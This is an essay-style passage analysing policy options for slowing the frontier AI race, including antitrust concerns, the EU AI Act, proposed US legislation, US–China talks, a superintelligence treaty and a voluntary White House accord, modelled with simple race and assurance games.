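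Specialists disagree about how serious the legal risk is. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are legally protected. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies made things harder for themselves by talking about a slowdown, when they could have presented common safety protocols as the aim and slower releases as a consequence.

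Clubic also describes a European case in which carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. Companies can misuse cooperation on safety in the same way, by agreeing on how little they will do.

Amodei wants the US government to issue a narrow waiver for some safety discussions. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an exemption. Law360 reported the administration's view of the request in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

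### Rules that bind every company

A law can impose restraint without an agreement between competitors. Amodei, quoted in The American Conservative, calls regulation the most effective way to slow down because it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find and report on them. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Felstead points out that the rules raise safety practices in a coordinated way, which makes them partly a remedy for racing as well as for error.

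The five-team race shows why a common minimum can help. If every team had to choose a safety level of at least 0.7, the risk of disaster would fall from 80% to 30%, and each team would still have the same chance of winning. If the law couldn't reach one team, that team would do best with a safety level of about 0.45. It would win 45% of the time, and the overall risk would be 41%, which is higher than if the rule covered every team but still about half the risk without the rule.

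Teams obey a rule only if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover. In another simple extension of the model, a team with no precautions pays a fine of 3% of the prize's value, and the fine shrinks in proportion as the team's safety level rises. This lowers the risk only from 80% to 77%. The fine for having no precautions would have to reach 80% of the prize before full precautions became stable. That is still far less than the liability the same teams would need to face after a disaster, which is four times the prize, because a regulator can fine the losers too. The European Commission can also demand that a provider withdraw a model from the market, which might cost a large company much more than the fine.

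The AI Act doesn't limit how quickly companies may improve their models, but the legislation Amodei outlined in November would. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, his ideas include government power to block unsafe models, safety thresholds companies must meet before going further, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. A waiting period would delay all American companies equally, so none would have to fear being overtaken by another, but foreign competitors would gain that time on all of them.

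The US government has already restrained individual companies without such a law. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government can evidently act when it wants to, but intervening against one model doesn't establish what other companies must do.

A general AI law would be hard to pass. Wiblin calculates in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that supporters would need 60 Senate votes to pass a bill, then 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a presidential veto. After the 2026 elections, the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, overriding a veto would require 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects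 narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protections, to do better.

Some evidence suggests that rules could reduce the danger from racing. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. The experts gave competitive dynamics, including rivalry between states, a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual, and it was among the most severe risks on the list. If governments and companies took pragmatic measures, that estimate fell below 10%, but the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks stayed above 10%. These figures are averages of personal judgements, and the experts may have imagined stronger measures than any government has adopted.

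### China and a ban on superintelligence

American and European rules can't stop a Chinese laboratory that sells its models elsewhere. In September the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Amodei welcomed the channel in his second essay. It could keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, and regular contact might build some of the trust that an agreement needs. But neither government has to slow down. Either could hide a project while the talks continued, and a third country with its own project wouldn't be taking part.

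Amodei wants to combine such contacts with controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Whether these policies are compatible depends on which problem the two countries have. In a race where capabilities are public, the leader can adopt a safety level equal to its lead without falling behind, so controls that widen the lead allow more precautions. If the problem is distrust, the same controls may look to China like evidence that the United States wants to win. Chinese state media already interpret Amodei's plan this way. *China Daily* wrote that a global framework excluding China "is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. But Wiblin thinks stronger controls would improve the American position in treaty negotiations. They would if China valued access to chips more than it feared the intentions behind the controls.

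Other campaigners want to ban superintelligence. More than 50,000 people have signed a Future of Life Institute open letter supporting a moratorium, according to a Center for AI Safety newsletter. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI that is too powerful for humans to control. If a single superintelligence anywhere would be a disaster, a ban in one country offers little protection unless other countries adopt one too. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty under which states would monitor large concentrations of AI chips. As a last resort, members would use force against a data centre that a country outside the treaty refused to shut down.

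A secret project may cause members to leave such a treaty, or it may cause the disaster directly. In the assurance game, restraint is the better choice for an actor who thinks there is more than a 40% chance that all the others are complying. The treaty could therefore survive even if every member thought there was a 50% chance that another member was cheating. But if a secret project existed and succeeded, the treaty would have protected nobody, even if every other member had complied.

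A treaty that made chips scarce and easy to trace would at least slow an outsider down. If it delayed a secret project by five years, the members would have that time to find the project or learn how to control a superintelligence. Sanctions against countries that refuse to join also slow them down, and make refusal less attractive. The threat of force could deter a small country, but against a nuclear power it might start the war that the treaty was meant to make less likely. The United States and China would therefore probably both have to join willingly.

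### The White House Accord

On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, have an outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the process. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's starting point, that every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

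This would help a company that has honestly misjudged a model. Several groups, including at least one from outside the company, would have a chance to find the mistake before the release. The benefit doesn't depend on what the other signatories do.

The choice of auditor could undo much of it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not create a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Suppose a company consults three equally accurate auditors about a harmful model (V = −1) and relies on the most favourable. At least one would approve the model 40% of the time, compared with 16% for a single auditor. The company would recreate the unilateralist's curse inside its own audit process. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which might prevent this if they settle on a common method.

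A company that gains by releasing first faces no penalty under the Accord for ignoring the auditor. It could also follow the whole procedure, learn that its model is dangerous, and release it anyway. The Accord does not require anyone to slow down, and no regulator can punish a signatory for breaking its promises.

The Accord's auditors report to a committee of each company's own board, so a rival doesn't necessarily learn what they found. This limits how much the Accord helps companies that distrust each other. Amodei wrote in November that the Accord supports steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but his evaluators would have access like an employee's and would verify commitments on behalf of people outside the company. The Accord mentions that turning its steps into law may make sense later. A law could add penalties and public reports, which would begin to address racing and distrust.

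The table shows how each measure would fare if one developer or state stayed out.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Main problem it addresses | If one developer or state stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Companies that volunteer | Honest error | The others still make fewer mistakes |
| Annual audits (SB 315) | Developers within the reach of Illinois law | Honest error | The others still make fewer mistakes |
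| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nobody | Racing and distrust, if it leads to new tools | No direct effect |
| Industry agreement to slow down | Companies that sign | Racing | The outsider may overtake the others, who then have a reason to leave |
| EU AI Act | Providers that offer models in the EU | Honest error and, to some extent, racing | The rule protects less but remains useful |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments, which agreed only to talk | Distrust | It reveals nothing about the outsider |
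| Treaty banning superintelligence | Member states | Weakest link | It fails if the outsider succeeds, but may delay that |
| White House Accord | Six companies, without legal force | Honest error | The others may still find their own mistakes |

### What the opponents assume

Trump refused to slow down American AI. The blogger Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Tom's Hardware quotes him as calling the idea that AI could take over the world a "HOAX".

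The hoax claim and the remark about winning are separate arguments. If the danger is a hoax, none of the three structures applies. The remark about winning assumes a race with a very large prize. Someone who accepts that the danger is real could still agree with it, but would have to show that the prize is worth the risk. If Trump has underestimated the danger, his error does more harm than a similar error by one company, because he can veto a law that would bind every company.

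Others accept the danger but argue that American restraint would hand the lead to China. They assume that China will keep developing AI whatever the United States does, and that a Chinese victory would be very bad. Amodei partly agrees. His reasons for opposing a pause include the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build it safely.

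Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties. If he would, his objection to a pause rests on distrust, and better verification could overcome it. But Amodei's other two reasons would apply even if China stopped, which suggests that he would not. In that case, he disagrees with supporters of a ban about how dangerous AI is and how much good it will do, and a reliable treaty would not change his mind.

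The argument about China is weaker against modest measures, because the United States could require evaluators or audits without giving up much of its lead. A long wait before each new model would give up more of it, and how long the United States could wait would depend on how far behind China is.

A third group of critics suspects the companies of protecting themselves. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to letting a few companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", and Ferguson similarly worries about barriers to new competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. These critics assume that the companies are competing for a prize and would use safety rules to keep it. The race model partly supports this view, since a leader benefits from any rule that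 stops others from catching up.

One of Anthropic's decisions doesn't fit this suspicion very well. Common Dreams quotes Amodei as saying that the company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It did so without an agreement that bound its rivals, though a company with a comfortable lead may lose little by waiting six weeks.

The criticism is also compatible with slowing down. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but he doubts that the industry should police itself. A legislature could set the thresholds instead and apply them only to the most capable models, which would spare small companies most of the cost. That would answer the objection to a cartel better than an antitrust waiver would.

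Entrenchment could lower the risk of an accident, since fewer actors usually means less danger in all three models. But a policy that eases the race by leaving two or three companies in control might increase the risk of extreme concentration of power. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, this was one of five risks that experts thought more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe even after pragmatic measures.
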